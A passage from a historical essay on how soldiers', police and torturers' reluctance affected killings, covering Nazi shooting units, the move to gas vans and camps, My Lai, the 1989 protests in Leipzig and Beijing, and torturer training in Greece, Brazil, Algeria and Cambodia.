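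Josef Sibille, the third commander, was a 47-year-old veteran of the First World War and a local leader of the Nazi teachers' organisation. After what he called a sleepless night, he told Commichau that his company would not shoot any Jews unless it caught them with partisans. Commichau asked when he would "be hard for once". Sibille answered that in this case he never would, and he refused again when Commichau gave him three days to comply. He later heard that people considered him a bit soft, but nothing else happened to him. Most of these details come from a letter Sibille wrote to a prosecutor in the 1950s, in which he presents himself favourably, but he also testified at Nöll's trial, and the court accepted his account.

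The fate of the Jews whom Sibille refused to kill is unclear. His refusal was much more effective than Magel's in one respect, because a company commander who refuses keeps his whole company from taking part. But Kuhls's company was stationed nearby, and SS and police units were shooting Jews across the region. German forces and their helpers later murdered most of the Jews of occupied Belarus. Sibille may have given the Jews in his area extra weeks or months, which would have saved any who escaped in that time.

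The court in Darmstadt that convicted Nöll and Zimber in 1956 considered what would have happened if Nöll had refused as well. It thought Commichau would probably have dismissed him as he had dismissed Sibille, but considered it just as possible that a protest from two of his three company commanders would have made Commichau reconsider. The regimental commander might also have stepped in, since he received a report about Kuhls's shootings on 9 October. The judges were trying to establish whether the defendants had had alternatives, so they may have been too hopeful. Nöll and Sibille did not act together, so the possibility was never tested.

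Historians know so much about Krucha partly by luck. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germans Sentenced for Murder of Jews in Ukrainian Township* mentions that Magel's wife told the authorities about the murders. Other officers may have acted like Sibille in units that no court examined.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Some of the soldiers refused to take part, including James Dursi and Robert Maples, who would not fire on villagers Lieutenant William Calley had gathered at a ditch. Calley and others shot the villagers instead.

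Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying over the village, landed between a group of villagers and the American soldiers approaching them. He told his crewmen, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, to shoot the Americans if they opened fire. He then persuaded other pilots to help fly the villagers to safety. The crew also rescued a child from the ditch. When Thompson got back to base, he reported the killing, and his complaint helped bring about an order to stop.

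By then most of the victims were dead, but a crew of three had saved about ten people directly and perhaps others through the order, even though the company still had plenty of men willing to shoot. Thompson succeeded because he got in the killers' way. He had a helicopter, armed crewmen, a radio and superiors outside the company's chain of command, while a rifleman at the ditch had only a weapon. A lone refuser who steps aside merely passes the task to someone else, but one who obstructs the killing can save lives even when replacements are available.

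### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers expected a massacre. East Germany's leaders had publicly supported the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing four months earlier. The forces in Leipzig did not fire, and the government fell within weeks.

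Reluctance among the security forces was one reason. Some militiamen did not turn up, and others said they would not use force on their neighbours. But the police and army did not change sides, and because they never received an order to shoot, it is uncertain how many would have disobeyed one. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in appealing for calm, the leadership in Berlin hesitated, and the commanders on the spot pulled their men back when they saw the size of the crowd. The Soviet Union had several hundred thousand troops in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. East Germany's leaders therefore had only their own doubtful forces to rely on, so even modest reluctance could matter a great deal.

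China's leaders were in a much stronger position. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the country's best, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors removed him, and the army advanced into the city under other officers. The leadership had also brought in units from many other parts of China. On the night of 3 June soldiers of the 38th were among those who fired on the crowds. The troops killed at least several hundred people and possibly thousands. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

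The crowds that blocked the army's first attempt to enter the city in May probably did more than Xu to delay the killing. A senior officer's refusal becomes a collective one only if his men follow him. Sibille's company stayed out when he refused, but Xu's army entered the city without him.

### Do defections reduce the number of deaths?

The best-known data on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns tried to remove a government or end an occupation. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large and varied crowds encourage defection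 because soldiers are more likely to have friends or relatives in them.

That argument helps explain why Leipzig turned out so differently from Józefów. The militiamen in Leipzig came from the same city as the marchers. The Hamburg policemen had been in Poland for less than three weeks and had no ties to the people they shot.

The link between defection and success doesn't prove that defection causes success. Soldiers have a strong incentive to change sides when a government already looks likely to fall, so some defections may result from a campaign's success. Alexei Anisin (2020) has criticised the underlying data for omitting campaigns and for counting some as nonviolent even though protesters rioted. Governments also seem to have adapted. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010.

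A campaign's success is also a poor measure of lives saved, since a government can kill thousands of people before it falls. Evan Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) studied mass killings directly and found that governments were almost three times less likely to carry them out against nonviolent uprisings than against violent ones. The safest campaigns were nonviolent, free of foreign interference and able to win over members of the military. Governments may, however, be less inclined to massacre those movements for reasons other than soldiers' reluctance.

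Syria shows that a government can lose much of its army and still kill on an enormous scale if it keeps enough loyal forces. Thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011 rather than fire on protesters. Some of them protected demonstrators, and many took up arms against the government. President Bashar al-Assad relied on units he trusted, and later also on fighters from Iran and Hezbollah and on Russian aircraft. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

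## Why the Nazi regime moved from shooting to gas

In the summer of 1941, German units in the Soviet Union killed Jews almost entirely by shooting them. A year later, the regime was killing most of its Jewish victims in gas chambers in occupied Poland. A common explanation is that shooting distressed the killers so much that their leaders looked for a method that was easier on them. If so, the shooters' reluctance changed how millions of people died but may not have saved anyone.

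### Making shooting easier for the shooters

Commanders began by changing how their men shot. At Gargždai in Lithuania, on the third day of the invasion, a firing party of twenty stood twenty metres from the victims, who faced them, and two men aimed at each person. Russell describes how men who stood well back saw less but aimed badly, so some of the wounded went into the graves alive, while moving closer improved their aim but made the sight much worse. Commanders then had the victims turn their backs, and many units settled on a single shot from behind at very close range, which hid the victim's face. Many Germans thought this more humane because death came at once.

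Most of these changes also saved time or labour. Victims who knelt at the edge of a pit fell into it when shot, so nobody had to drag the bodies. The changes are therefore weak evidence that commanders were mainly worried about their men's nerves.

Commanders also passed the shooting to others. On 25 July 1941 Himmler authorised auxiliary police units of Ukrainians, Belarusians, Lithuanians, Latvians and Estonians, on the grounds that the SS and police had too few men. A member of Einsatzgruppe A gave a different reason for using local men, which was to "preserve the psychological equilibrium of our own people". The number of auxiliaries grew from 33,000 at the end of 1941 to 300,000 by January 1943, though not all of them killed.

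In August 1941 Paul Blobel, the commander of Sonderkommando 4a, told his subordinate August Häfner to have about 90 small children shot at Belaya Tserkov in Ukraine. Häfner objected that the Waffen-SS men were too young for it and that his own men had small children. After they had argued for ten minutes, Häfner suggested using the Ukrainian militia instead, and Blobel agreed, which shifted the strain of the killing from the Germans to the militiamen. Häfner recalled that the militiamen stood around trembling before they shot the children.

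### Himmler at Minsk

On 15 August 1941 Himmler visited Minsk and asked Arthur Nebe, who commanded Einsatzgruppe B, to have about 100 people shot so that he could watch. Himmler's chief of staff, Karl Wolff, later said that Himmler had never seen anyone killed before. Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS commander who later went into hospital, remembered that Himmler was white-faced and stared at the ground during each volley. When the marksmen wounded but did not kill the two women in the group, Himmler screamed at the squad's commander to stop torturing them and kill them.

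Himmler then gave a speech to the men. According to Grobman's *The Holocaust as a Moral Choice*, he called their task repulsive but told them their consciences were clear, because he alone was responsible before God and Hitler. Bach-Zelewski, whose troops had killed thousands of Jews that month, claimed to have told Himmler that the shooters were finished for the rest of their lives and that the SS was training "either neurotics or savages". He made this claim after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as an officer who had objected.

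Himmler also visited an institution for the mentally ill and told Nebe to kill the patients. Nebe had already told his deputy that he could not ask his troops to shoot such people. According to Russell, Himmler replied that the day's events had convinced him that shooting was not the most humane method, and he asked Nebe to think about others.

Nebe sent for Albert Widmann, a chemist with the criminal police who had helped develop the gassing of psychiatric patients in Germany. In September they tried to kill patients near Minsk with explosives, which failed horribly, and then killed patients at Mogilev with exhaust fumes. Russell credits the idea to Nebe, who had once nearly died when he fell asleep drunk in his garage with the engine running. But according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Einsatzgruppen*, Widmann discussed exhaust gas with his director before he left Berlin and took the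 pipes with him.

During his Minsk visit, Himmler made a request to Nebe about psychiatric patients, whom the squads found exceptionally hard to shoot. The visit is often presented as the moment when he saw what shooting did to his men and decided on gas. He may well have been shaken, but the request doesn't show that he was already looking for another way to kill Jews. His units went on shooting Jews in much larger numbers over the next few weeks.

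### The gas vans

Walter Rauff's technical department at the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the security police, turned Nebe's idea into a vehicle. Wartime officials used vague names such as "special vehicle", and Beer notes in *The Development of the Gas-van in the Murdering of the Jews* that people began to say "gas van" only later. The Einsatzgruppen received about 15 vans from November 1941.

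Several of the men involved said the purpose was to relieve the shooters. Rauff's subordinate Friedrich Pradel said that firing squads in Russia were having frequent nervous breakdowns. Rauff himself, in a statement that Klee and colleagues reprint, could not say whether he had had misgivings about the vans. He said his main concern had been that shooting put a great strain on the men, which the vans would remove. Holocaust Controversies (2011), a blog that rebuts Holocaust denial, dates his testimony to 1972 and describes it as voluntary. Rauff was living in Chile, which had refused to extradite him, so he had less to gain from a convenient story than a man on trial.

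August Becker, who inspected the gas vans, agreed with Rauff, but he was not a fully independent witness. Rauff had given him the official reason in December 1941, telling him that the stress on the firing squads was no longer bearable.

Becker's letter to Rauff of 16 May 1942, translated in GHDI's *SS Untersturmführer Dr. August Becker to SS-Obersturmbannführer Walter Rauff*, is better evidence because he wrote it during the war as a practical report to his superior. Some units were making their own men unload the bodies, and Becker warned of "immense psychological injuries", if not at once then later. The men complained of headaches after each unloading. Their commanders still refused to use prisoners for the job because they feared escapes, which evidently mattered more to them than the strain on their men. Becker was concerned enough about that strain to want an order protecting the men.

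Much of the letter is about mud and brakes. The larger vans skidded after half an hour of rain, and the execution sites were usually 10 to 15 kilometres from the main roads. Becker had shutters fitted to some of the vans to make them look like caravans, but civilians already called them "death vans", and he doubted that they would stay secret for long.

The vans also distressed the crews in ways that shooting had not. The victims took many minutes to die, and the men could hear them screaming and beating on the walls. When the doors opened, the bodies were entangled and filthy. In 1972 a Munich court described how an officer named Schuchart refused to use the vans again after his men complained and he could not persuade them to do the work. He had told one of the men that he himself would rather be shot than go into the van. Einsatzgruppe C came to rely on its vans, but other units used them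 little and went back to shooting or left the killing to auxiliaries.

Reluctance had therefore stopped Schuchart's men from using the gas vans, which were supposed to overcome it. But the men had an alternative, and nothing suggests that their complaints saved anyone. The historian Raul Hilberg concluded that the vans were not the cure-all Himmler had hoped for. In 1942 Heinz Jost, the new commander of Einsatzgruppe A, was still worried enough about his men's mental state to raise it with Himmler, who asked him whether he was a philosopher.

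There were also too few vans. FCIT's *Gassing Vans* reproduces a message to Berlin from an SS officer named Truehe, who wrote that a transport of Jews reached the security police in Belarus every week and that the three vans there were not enough. He asked for another.

### From vans to fixed camps

The gas vans killed far more people where they travelled little. From 8 December 1941 a unit under Herbert Lange murdered Jews at Chełmno, a village in German-annexed western Poland. Lange's men had spent the previous two years killing psychiatric patients, some of them in an earlier van that used bottled gas. At Chełmno they at first drove the victims to the burial site while the gas was killing them. Later they kept the vans inside the camp until everyone was dead, so that the villagers would not hear the screams.

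TracesOfWar's *Letter of Willy Just about the gas vans* reproduces a note of 5 June 1942 that records 97,000 people killed since December in three vans, probably those at Chełmno. That is about 540 people a day, whereas the shooters at Babyn Yar had killed about 17,000 a day. But Chełmno needed no large force of shooters and could keep going for months. The note also includes a proposal to remove the vans' observation windows because the crews hardly ever looked through them.

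Chełmno's origins had little to do with the strain on firing squads. In July 1941, a month before Himmler went to Minsk, Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS official in the region, wrote to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews. Höppner warned that there would not be enough food for all the Jews that winter, and suggested that using some fast-acting agent to kill those who could not work might be more humane than letting them starve. That autumn the regime sent 20,000 more Jews and 5,000 Roma to the crowded Łódź ghetto, and the regional governor wanted room for them.

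The Nazi regime killed between 1.5 and 1.7 million people in about 20 months at the Operation Reinhard camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, which had permanent gas chambers close to railway lines. At the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the genocide, the representative of the German administration in occupied Poland asked them to begin with the Jews there. He gave two reasons, neither related to the killers' feelings: transport would not be a major problem, and most of the Jews were unfit for work.

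Gassing at Auschwitz developed separately. Guards there had grown tired of shooting Soviet prisoners of war when, in September 1941, the deputy commandant tested the pesticide Zyklon B on a group of prisoners. Höss, the commandant, wrote that he was relieved that "we were to be spared all those blood-baths". The regime later used the same gas to murder Jews from all over Europe.

### What the Nazis meant by "humane"

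Russell makes the most developed case that strain on the killers drove the change. He argues that Nazis of every rank searched for what they called a humane method of killing, and that they had four conditions in mind. The victims should not know they were about to die. The killers should not have to touch, see or hear them dying. The bodies should show no sign of violence, and death should be instantaneous.

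Shooting met only the last condition well. Zyklon B met the others better, at least for the Germans, who made Jewish prisoners remove the bodies. Franz Stangl, who commanded Sobibor and then Treblinka, said that most of the Germans in the camps never saw anyone dying or dead. He avoided the barracks where the victims undressed because he could not bring himself to lie to them. Becker likewise wanted the van drivers to set their engines differently, because he believed that if they followed his instructions, people would fall asleep instead of suffocating.

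The first condition is harder to interpret. At Stutthof camp in 1944, SS men gassed Jewish women in a railway carriage after telling them that they were going to work in a darning shop. One guard wore a railwayman's uniform and blew a whistle. Russell thinks force would have been quicker, so the deception must have been partly for the killers, who did not want to face terrified women. But he accepts that deception also kept victims docile, and twenty or thirty people who board a carriage willingly are much easier to manage than people who fight. The Stutthof case alone can't separate the two motives.

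Gas did not remove the distress altogether. Höss remembered two small children who would not leave their game to go into the gas chamber. He nodded to a junior officer, who carried them in struggling while their mother wept. He wrote that he had longed to disappear but could not show any emotion because everyone was looking at him. He was reluctant in the sense used here, but he still signaled for the killing to continue.

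### Why strain was not the only reason

Gas mostly did not replace shooting in the places where the shooters were, so it gave them little relief. This suggests that relieving them was not its main purpose. In an expert report published on HDOT, a site about the Holocaust denier David Irving's libel case, Browning explains that shooting was the most common method in the territories Germany occupied after June 1941, except in the Białystok district and part of Galicia. The Germans used gas chambers to kill most of the Jews of central and western Poland and those they deported there from the rest of Europe.

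The regime considered gassing on Soviet territory. In October 1941 Erhard Wetzel, an official of the ministry for the occupied East, wrote that staff from Hitler's chancellery were willing to help set up gassing equipment in Riga. He complained that shootings in Vilnius had taken place in public, so he was concerned about secrecy. The SS also ordered a large crematorium for Mogilev. The historian Christian Gerlach thinks it was for a camp to kill Jews from western and central Europe rather than local Jews. Planners meant to bring the victims by river because the army had priority on the railways, but the waterways were too badly damaged, and the planners dropped the project in 1942.

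Russell's answer to the argument from geography is that the shooters found it especially hard to kill Jews from Germany, who looked and sounded like them. Wilhelm Kube, who ran the civil administration in Minsk, objected to shooting people from "our cultural milieu". But Heydrich overruled him, and the Germans later shot those Jews too. In November 1941 Karl Jäger's unit shot nearly 3,000 German Jews soon after they reached Kaunas. A few days later, Himmler tried to stop the shooting of 1,000 Jews from Berlin outside Riga, but his order came too late. Russell acknowledges that Himmler's reason is unclear. The episode at least shows that a commander who wanted German Jews killed could find men to shoot them.

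The regime also already knew how to kill with gas. From early 1940, before any Einsatzgruppe had entered the Soviet Union, it murdered about 70,000 patients with carbon monoxide in the "euthanasia" programme. An encyclopaedia entry on Jewish Virtual Library credits the first gassing experiment to Christian Wirth, a police officer who later became the first commandant of Belzec. Hitler officially halted the programme in August 1941 after protests, especially from the churches, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. The halt freed the programme's gassing experts, whom the regime first thought of sending to the Baltic region and then used to build and run the camps in Poland. The regime might have adopted gas even if no shooter had complained, because it already had the people and the method.

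The leaders were also short of men. In mid-July 1941 Nebe said he had too few to carry out his orders. When Blobel had his breakdown that month, Häfner heard him say that it was impossible to shoot so many Jews and that someone should plough them into the ground. He was plainly in distress, partly because of the number of people he had been ordered to kill.

After the invasion of Poland, Eduard Könekamp, an official of the German Foreign Institute, told his colleagues that there were too many Jews to shoot and that "one can't simply shoot women and children". Höss gave almost the same two reasons after the war. This agreement makes it likely that strain was one of the leaders' real concerns, but nobody appears to have ranked the two reasons at the time. Jeckeln testified that Himmler also gave him two reasons in December 1941, saying that shooting was too complicated and affected people badly.

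Historians disagree about how much the strain on the killers drove the move to gas. Longerich, in *The Systematic Character of the National Socialist Policy*, gives it much less weight than Russell does. He describes a centrally directed policy to murder more and more people in ever shorter periods, and says the full system was working by July 1942. Grobman falls between them and treats the psychological toll as one problem and the shortage of men as another. Goldhagen (2015) agrees with Russell about the motive and argues that the Nazis built death factories to distance the killers from their victims, but he thinks this made almost no difference to the number of dead.

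### Shooting continued to the end

Even after it had gas chambers, the SS still chose shooting when it wanted to kill a great many people quickly and by surprise. On 3 and 4 November 1943, more than two years after the Minsk visit, SS men and police shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers at Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa in eastern Poland, in an operation they called Erntefest ("harvest festival"). Prisoners had revolted at Treblinka and Sobibor in the previous months, and Himmler wanted the remaining Jewish workers dead before they could do the same. At Majdanek, they shot about 18,000 people in a single day because the camp's gas chambers were far too small to kill so many that quickly.

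At Auschwitz, the choice between shooting and gas depended on the size of the group. Lifton quotes a prisoner who worked at the crematoria and remembered that a sergeant shot small groups himself because "it didn't pay to gas them". Sparing the sergeant the strain of shooting apparently played no part in the choice.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that about 2.7 million Jews died at the five main killing centres, nearly all of them by gas, and that about 2 million died in mass shootings and related massacres. Another 800,000 to 1 million died in ghettos and camps, chiefly from hunger, disease and brutal treatment, and at least 250,000 died in other violence. Gas therefore accounts for a little under half of the deaths, and shooting for about a third. Russell estimates that about 25 percent were shot, probably because he counts mainly the 1.4 million victims on Soviet territory.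 The museum's figures fit Goldhagen's statement that Germans and their helpers killed about half of the Jewish victims by non-industrial means.

### Would fewer people have died without gas?

Russell thinks that without the "humane" methods the toll would have been much lower, because the men would have refused to go on. His main example is the SS Cavalry Brigade, which Himmler sent into the Pripet marshes, in what is now southern Belarus and northern Ukraine, in the summer of 1941. Himmler ordered one part of the brigade to shoot all the male Jews and drive the women into the swamps. Franz Magill, who commanded that part, reported that the water was too shallow to drown them. About 20,000 women and children survived for another year, until they were killed in a separate operation.

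Russell says Magill's men flatly refused to kill everyone. Their distaste for shooting women may well have mattered, but Himmler had not ordered them to shoot the women. Gustav Lombard's men, in the same brigade, killed about 1,000 men, women and children a day between 1 and 11 August. Himmler then promoted Lombard and demoted Magill. This is real evidence that reluctance could delay killing, and a year's delay mattered greatly to anyone who escaped in that time. It is much weaker evidence that the regime would have given up.

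Goldhagen argues the opposite, pointing out that sending people hundreds of miles to a gas chamber was less efficient than killing them where they lived. Gariwo's *How Auschwitz is misunderstood* quotes his further argument that the killers in Rwanda, who mostly had machetes and clubs, kept up a higher daily rate of killing than the Germans. This comparison may hold for the whole war but not for its worst months. Lewi Stone's estimate of about 15,000 deaths a day during Operation Reinhard is nearly twice the rate he used for Rwanda.

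Galicia, in the south-east of occupied Poland, allows a better comparison because gassing at the Belzec camp ended in December 1942, when about 161,000 Jews were still alive in the district by the SS's count. By the end of June 1943 the SS reported about 21,000, all in labour camps. The police and their auxiliaries had shot most of the others. In the terms of the simple model, even after two years of shooting they had enough killing capacity without gas to murder nearly everyone within reach in six months.

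Without gas, the death toll in much of Poland would probably not have been much lower either, because the Jews there were already in ghettos and could not leave. The killing would have taken longer and needed more men, and some people would have used the extra time to hide or flee.

Slower killing was more likely to save Jews in countries where Germany depended on a local government, because that government might stop cooperating. In the spring of 1944 the Germans and the Hungarian authorities deported more than 400,000 Jews to Auschwitz in eight weeks, or over 7,000 a day. PBS reports that the camp's crematoria could dispose of about 4,400 bodies a day and that a serious bottleneck developed in May. In July the Hungarian leader, Miklós Horthy, stopped the deportations while most of Budapest's Jews were still in the city. To shoot people at the same rate, the SS would have needed a large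 force of shooters when the army was desperate for men. If the SS had worked at half the speed, perhaps 200,000 more people would still have been in Hungary when Horthy stopped the trains, though many might have died later.

Gas therefore probably raised Hungary's death toll. If the shooters' distress was one reason the regime developed it, their reluctance may have led to more Hungarian deaths than it prevented.

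## How other regimes secured torturers and killers, or did without them

The Nazi leadership made killing easier for its men partly by changing the method. This is harder to do with torture, because the torturer has to watch and listen to the victim to know when to press harder and when to stop. Military and police organisations in Greece, Brazil, French Algeria and Cambodia focused mainly on the torturers themselves rather than the method. Other leaders let people die of hunger, which required hardly any killers.

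### Turning conscripts into torturers

A military junta ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and its military police, the ESA, tortured suspected opponents. After the junta fell, courts in Athens tried some of the men. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros studied the testimony of 21 former soldiers and later interviewed 16 of them. The soldiers were all conscripts, and in *The Education of a Torturer* (1986), Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros found no record of delinquent or disturbed behaviour before their military service. The ESA took physically strong recruits from anticommunist families, then looked among them for men who were aggressive and intelligent, kept quiet and would inform on other recruits.

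Training began with officers punching and flogging the recruits and making them run until they collapsed, while telling them how lucky they were to join a corps whose men could "even flog a major". The officers picked some recruits for the section that tortured political prisoners. These men started by carrying food to the cells. Then they stood guard while older soldiers tortured prisoners, and now and then had to give a prisoner a few blows themselves. Next they took part in group beatings, which the men called "tea parties", and later they used a wider range of methods. The commander announced the final promotion, to warder or chief torturer, without warning, so the new man had no time to think it over.

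*The ordinary people who are capable of evil* (Daly, 1992) reports Haritos-Fatouros's view that the ESA avoided sadists because they might get carried away. Only one of the soldiers Haritos-Fatouros interviewed thought torture was justified. The officers had not selected him, and she suspected this was because he was too unwilling to obey. One case is weak evidence, but if she was right, the ESA valued control more than enthusiasm.

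Everything known about this training comes from men who completed it. Nobody counted the recruits who failed or got out of it, so we can't know from the study what share of ordinary conscripts would have become torturers. The men also had a reason to describe themselves as products of their training, because it made them seem less responsible for what they did. One told Haritos-Fatouros that the trainers "aimed to produce tools". The trial record is also partly second-hand. Amnesty International wrote its report on the first trial from newspaper transcripts because the official minutes were only notes. On the other hand, many of the men had already served their sentences when they gave interviews, and Haritos-Fatouros had little reason to excuse them, since the regime had once arrested her.

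Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros also judge that strain did not make torturers in Argentina and elsewhere disobey, though it should have in time, since they did repugnant things for long periods.

### What the work did to torturers

Brazil's military government, in power from 1964 to 1985, also used policemen to torture and murder its opponents. No trials followed, so researchers had to find the men themselves. Martha Huggins, Haritos-Fatouros and Philip Zimbardo interviewed 23 policemen for their book *Violence Workers* (2002), 14 of them direct perpetrators according to the publisher, UC Press. In a lecture, *Moral universes of Brazilian torturers*, Huggins gives a total of 27, with the same 14 admitting to torture or killing. The researchers stopped when they felt they were in real danger.

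The political scientist Darius Rejali, who reviewed the book, writes in *Torturers, Killers, and Their Work* that members of death squads suffered less job-related stress than torturers. Men who stayed on good terms with colleagues, relatives and friends outside the police coped better with burnout, but the secrecy that protected the work made these ties harder to keep.

Rejali has since explained the difference in an interview, Willamette Week's *Darius Rejali*. He calls torture labour-intensive and considers burnout a bigger problem for torturers than post-traumatic stress disorder. He says they sleep badly, become nervous and oversensitive, drink and sometimes think of suicide, and that they regard death-squad work as more dramatic and less demanding than their own. By his account, the men who give the orders burn out less than those who carry them out, and men with strong ideological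 or religious commitments have fewer difficulties or none.

This is the most direct comparison of torturers with killers, but it covers very few men. The research began eight years after the dictatorship ended, so the men were speaking from memory, and their later lives may have coloured what they remembered. Rodolfo Espinoza, who reported on the study for the magazine Brazzil, mentions alcoholism and poverty, and says that only three of the 27 rose to managerial posts. He adds that policemen despised torturers more than murderers, so part of the torturers' extra stress could have come from their low standing among colleagues. A larger sample would help, but, excluding Nazis, Rejali has found fewer than 140 torturers since the Second World War who have described their work to journalists, academics or doctors.

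Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist in French Algeria who sided with the rebels during the war of independence, had the unusual advantage of treating torturers while they were still at work. His notes on two European policemen appear in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961).

The younger man, aged 28, heard screams at night, so he closed the shutters even in summer and stuffed his ears with cotton. He could tell from a prisoner's voice which stage an interrogation had reached, and said the screaming had made him laugh at first but later unnerved him. Walter Mattner, the Austrian policeman, had changed in the opposite direction, as his hand trembled at first but soon stopped. One day Fanon's patient had a panic attack after coming across a man he had helped to torture, who was in the same hospital. The victim, thinking the policeman had come to take him back, tried to kill himself. Fanon put the policeman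 on sick leave, and the authorities eventually sent him home to France on medical grounds.

The other patient was a 30-year-old inspector who sometimes tortured for ten hours without a break. He had begun to beat his children, including a 20-month-old baby, and one evening he tied his wife to a chair. His superiors refused him sick leave, and he did not want to resign. He asked Fanon to help him torture with a clear conscience, and he stayed in his job.

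So the police lost only one of these men, and the one they kept was arguably in the worse state. Two cases are too few to show how common such collapses were, and both men had reached a psychiatrist because something was already wrong. Nothing in either case suggests that a prisoner suffered less because his torturer was ill, and French forces went on torturing suspects throughout the war.

### Schooling and fear at S-21

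The Khmer Rouge held at least 12,273 people at S-21, its main security prison in Phnom Penh, between 1975 and January 1979, and killed nearly all of them. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, ran the prison for most of that time. The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a UN-backed tribunal, convicted him, and its *Judgement* (2010) describes how he found and trained his staff. He brought some from an earlier prison, and asked permission to recruit about 60 poor and barely educated teenagers from one province because he wanted people whom nobody else had trained. He told the court that his teaching had changed them "from the gentle to become cruel".

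Interrogation training took place once a year in 1977 but monthly or weekly in 1978. Duch said one purpose was to stop his staff from killing prisoners before they confessed. A notebook from the prison contained instructions for interrogators to beat people so that they would talk and not die. Duch evidently worried about too much violence as well as too little. He divided the interrogators into a "cold" group, which used no physical violence, a "hot" group, which used it immediately, and a "chewing" group, which mixed the two approaches over a longer period. Staff often moved prisoners back and forth between the groups.

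The staff also had good reason to be afraid. The prisoner list includes 155 people who had worked at S-21. *Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum* (2023), a post on a tour blog, puts the prison's total staff at 1,720. If that is right, about one employee in eleven was imprisoned there. The indictment in a later case, ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre*, alleges that cadres could be sent to a labour camp for minor offences, and that anyone who let a prisoner escape or die before interrogation was considered a traitor. It also cites witnesses who thought most of the arrested staff had done nothing serious.

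German policemen who declined to shoot risked a reprimand or a transfer, but staff at S-21 could reasonably expect to be killed for much less, so their obedience is poor evidence that they were willing. Even Duch said he had tried to get a post at the Ministry of Industry instead, and then accepted the S-21 post because "my duty is my duty". As a defendant he had a motive to say this, but under that regime it could also be true.

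### Techniques for keeping people at the work

In these cases and the German ones, organisations used seven techniques to get people to torture or kill and to keep them doing it. It is much harder to establish whether each technique worked than whether it was tried.

The ESA selected for willingness by choosing recruits from anticommunist families. This probably helped, since torturers who believed in their cause suffered less, according to Rejali. But no one followed the recruits whom the officers passed over, and they might have done the job just as well.

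The Greek sequence from carrying food to beating prisoners is the best description of gradual training. Such training may well ease people into torture, but people have also tortured and killed without it. The policemen at Józefów began shooting a few hours after they heard the order. Five Books recounts how an American tank unit in Iraq with little left to do ended up guarding prisoners and torturing them. Two of its members later killed themselves. Preparation might have spared them some of the guilt.

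In Brazil one group of policemen captured suspects and another interrogated them. According to Huggins, the captors would say that they had tortured no one and did not know what had happened afterwards. Dividing the tasks gave these men an excuse, but they might not have refused to do both.

Rotating the men kept the shooting going at Babyn Yar, but rotation worked less well with torturers in Algeria. Fanon's inspector said that he and his colleagues took turns. But they kept torturing after they were worn out because, he said, they hated to hand over a prisoner who might be about to talk and let the next man get the credit.

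When the men in the same inspector's unit had hurt their fists, they brought in "Senegalese", the French name for colonial soldiers from West Africa. The inspector complained that these soldiers either injured a prisoner too badly within half an hour or hit too softly to achieve anything. The German commanders who gave shootings to local militiamen did not have this problem, because a shooter needs to know very little about the victim. The evidence that helpers can replace reluctant men is therefore strong for killing but rather weak for interrogation.

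The ESA rewarded its torturers with leave, often straight after they had forced a confession, and with free restaurant meals, the use of police cars and help finding a job after service. Officers presumably tied leave to confessions because they thought it worked. They also warned that a guard who helped a prisoner would take the prisoner's place and be flogged by the whole platoon, so no one can say how much the rewards achieved by themselves.

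The technique with the weakest evidence is implicating everyone so that no one can inform on the rest. A Brazilian soldier told Huggins that he first killed after a captain decided to get rid of some people who had seen another soldier commit murder. The captain drew his pistol and gave it to a lieutenant, who gave it to a corporal, who looked at the soldier and told him he had to do it. Everyone who had held the pistol now shared the secret. But perhaps none of the soldier's three superiors wanted to fire, and each passed the job to someone less able to refuse.

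### Killing by deprivation

Leaders can avoid most of these difficulties if they kill by withholding food, shelter or medicine. The Germans captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the six months after invading the Soviet Union. Two million prisoners died within months, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Soviet prisoners of war*. If that took about eight months, more than 8,000 men died a day, roughly the rate Lewi Stone used for the Rwandan genocide. By the end of the war more than three million had died, mostly from malnutrition and exposure, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

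The work was mostly ordinary military administration. In August 1941 the army set a ration of 2,200 calories a day for prisoners who worked, too little to keep them alive for long. Many received 700 at most, and the museum's encyclopedia describes bread that army suppliers made from sugar beet husks and straw flour. In October the army cut rations for prisoners unfit to work. The following month, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Quartermaster-General Eduard Wagner said that these men had to die of starvation.

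According to an estimate on Weapons and Warfare, the larger camps each lost up to 400 prisoners a day from October. Einsatzgruppe D killed an average of about 250 people a day over its year of shooting, so a single camp could exceed that on its worst days. Guards shot many prisoners, and people still had to draw up the ration tables, deliver the bread and guard the fence. But the great majority died without anyone having to look at a particular man and decide to kill him.

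A guard who pitied the prisoners could do little for them. He might pass someone a piece of bread, but he could not feed the camp. Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* quotes a September 1941 circular to guards, under which leniency was "out of line" even towards obedient and hard-working prisoners. This suggests the army expected some guards to be kind.

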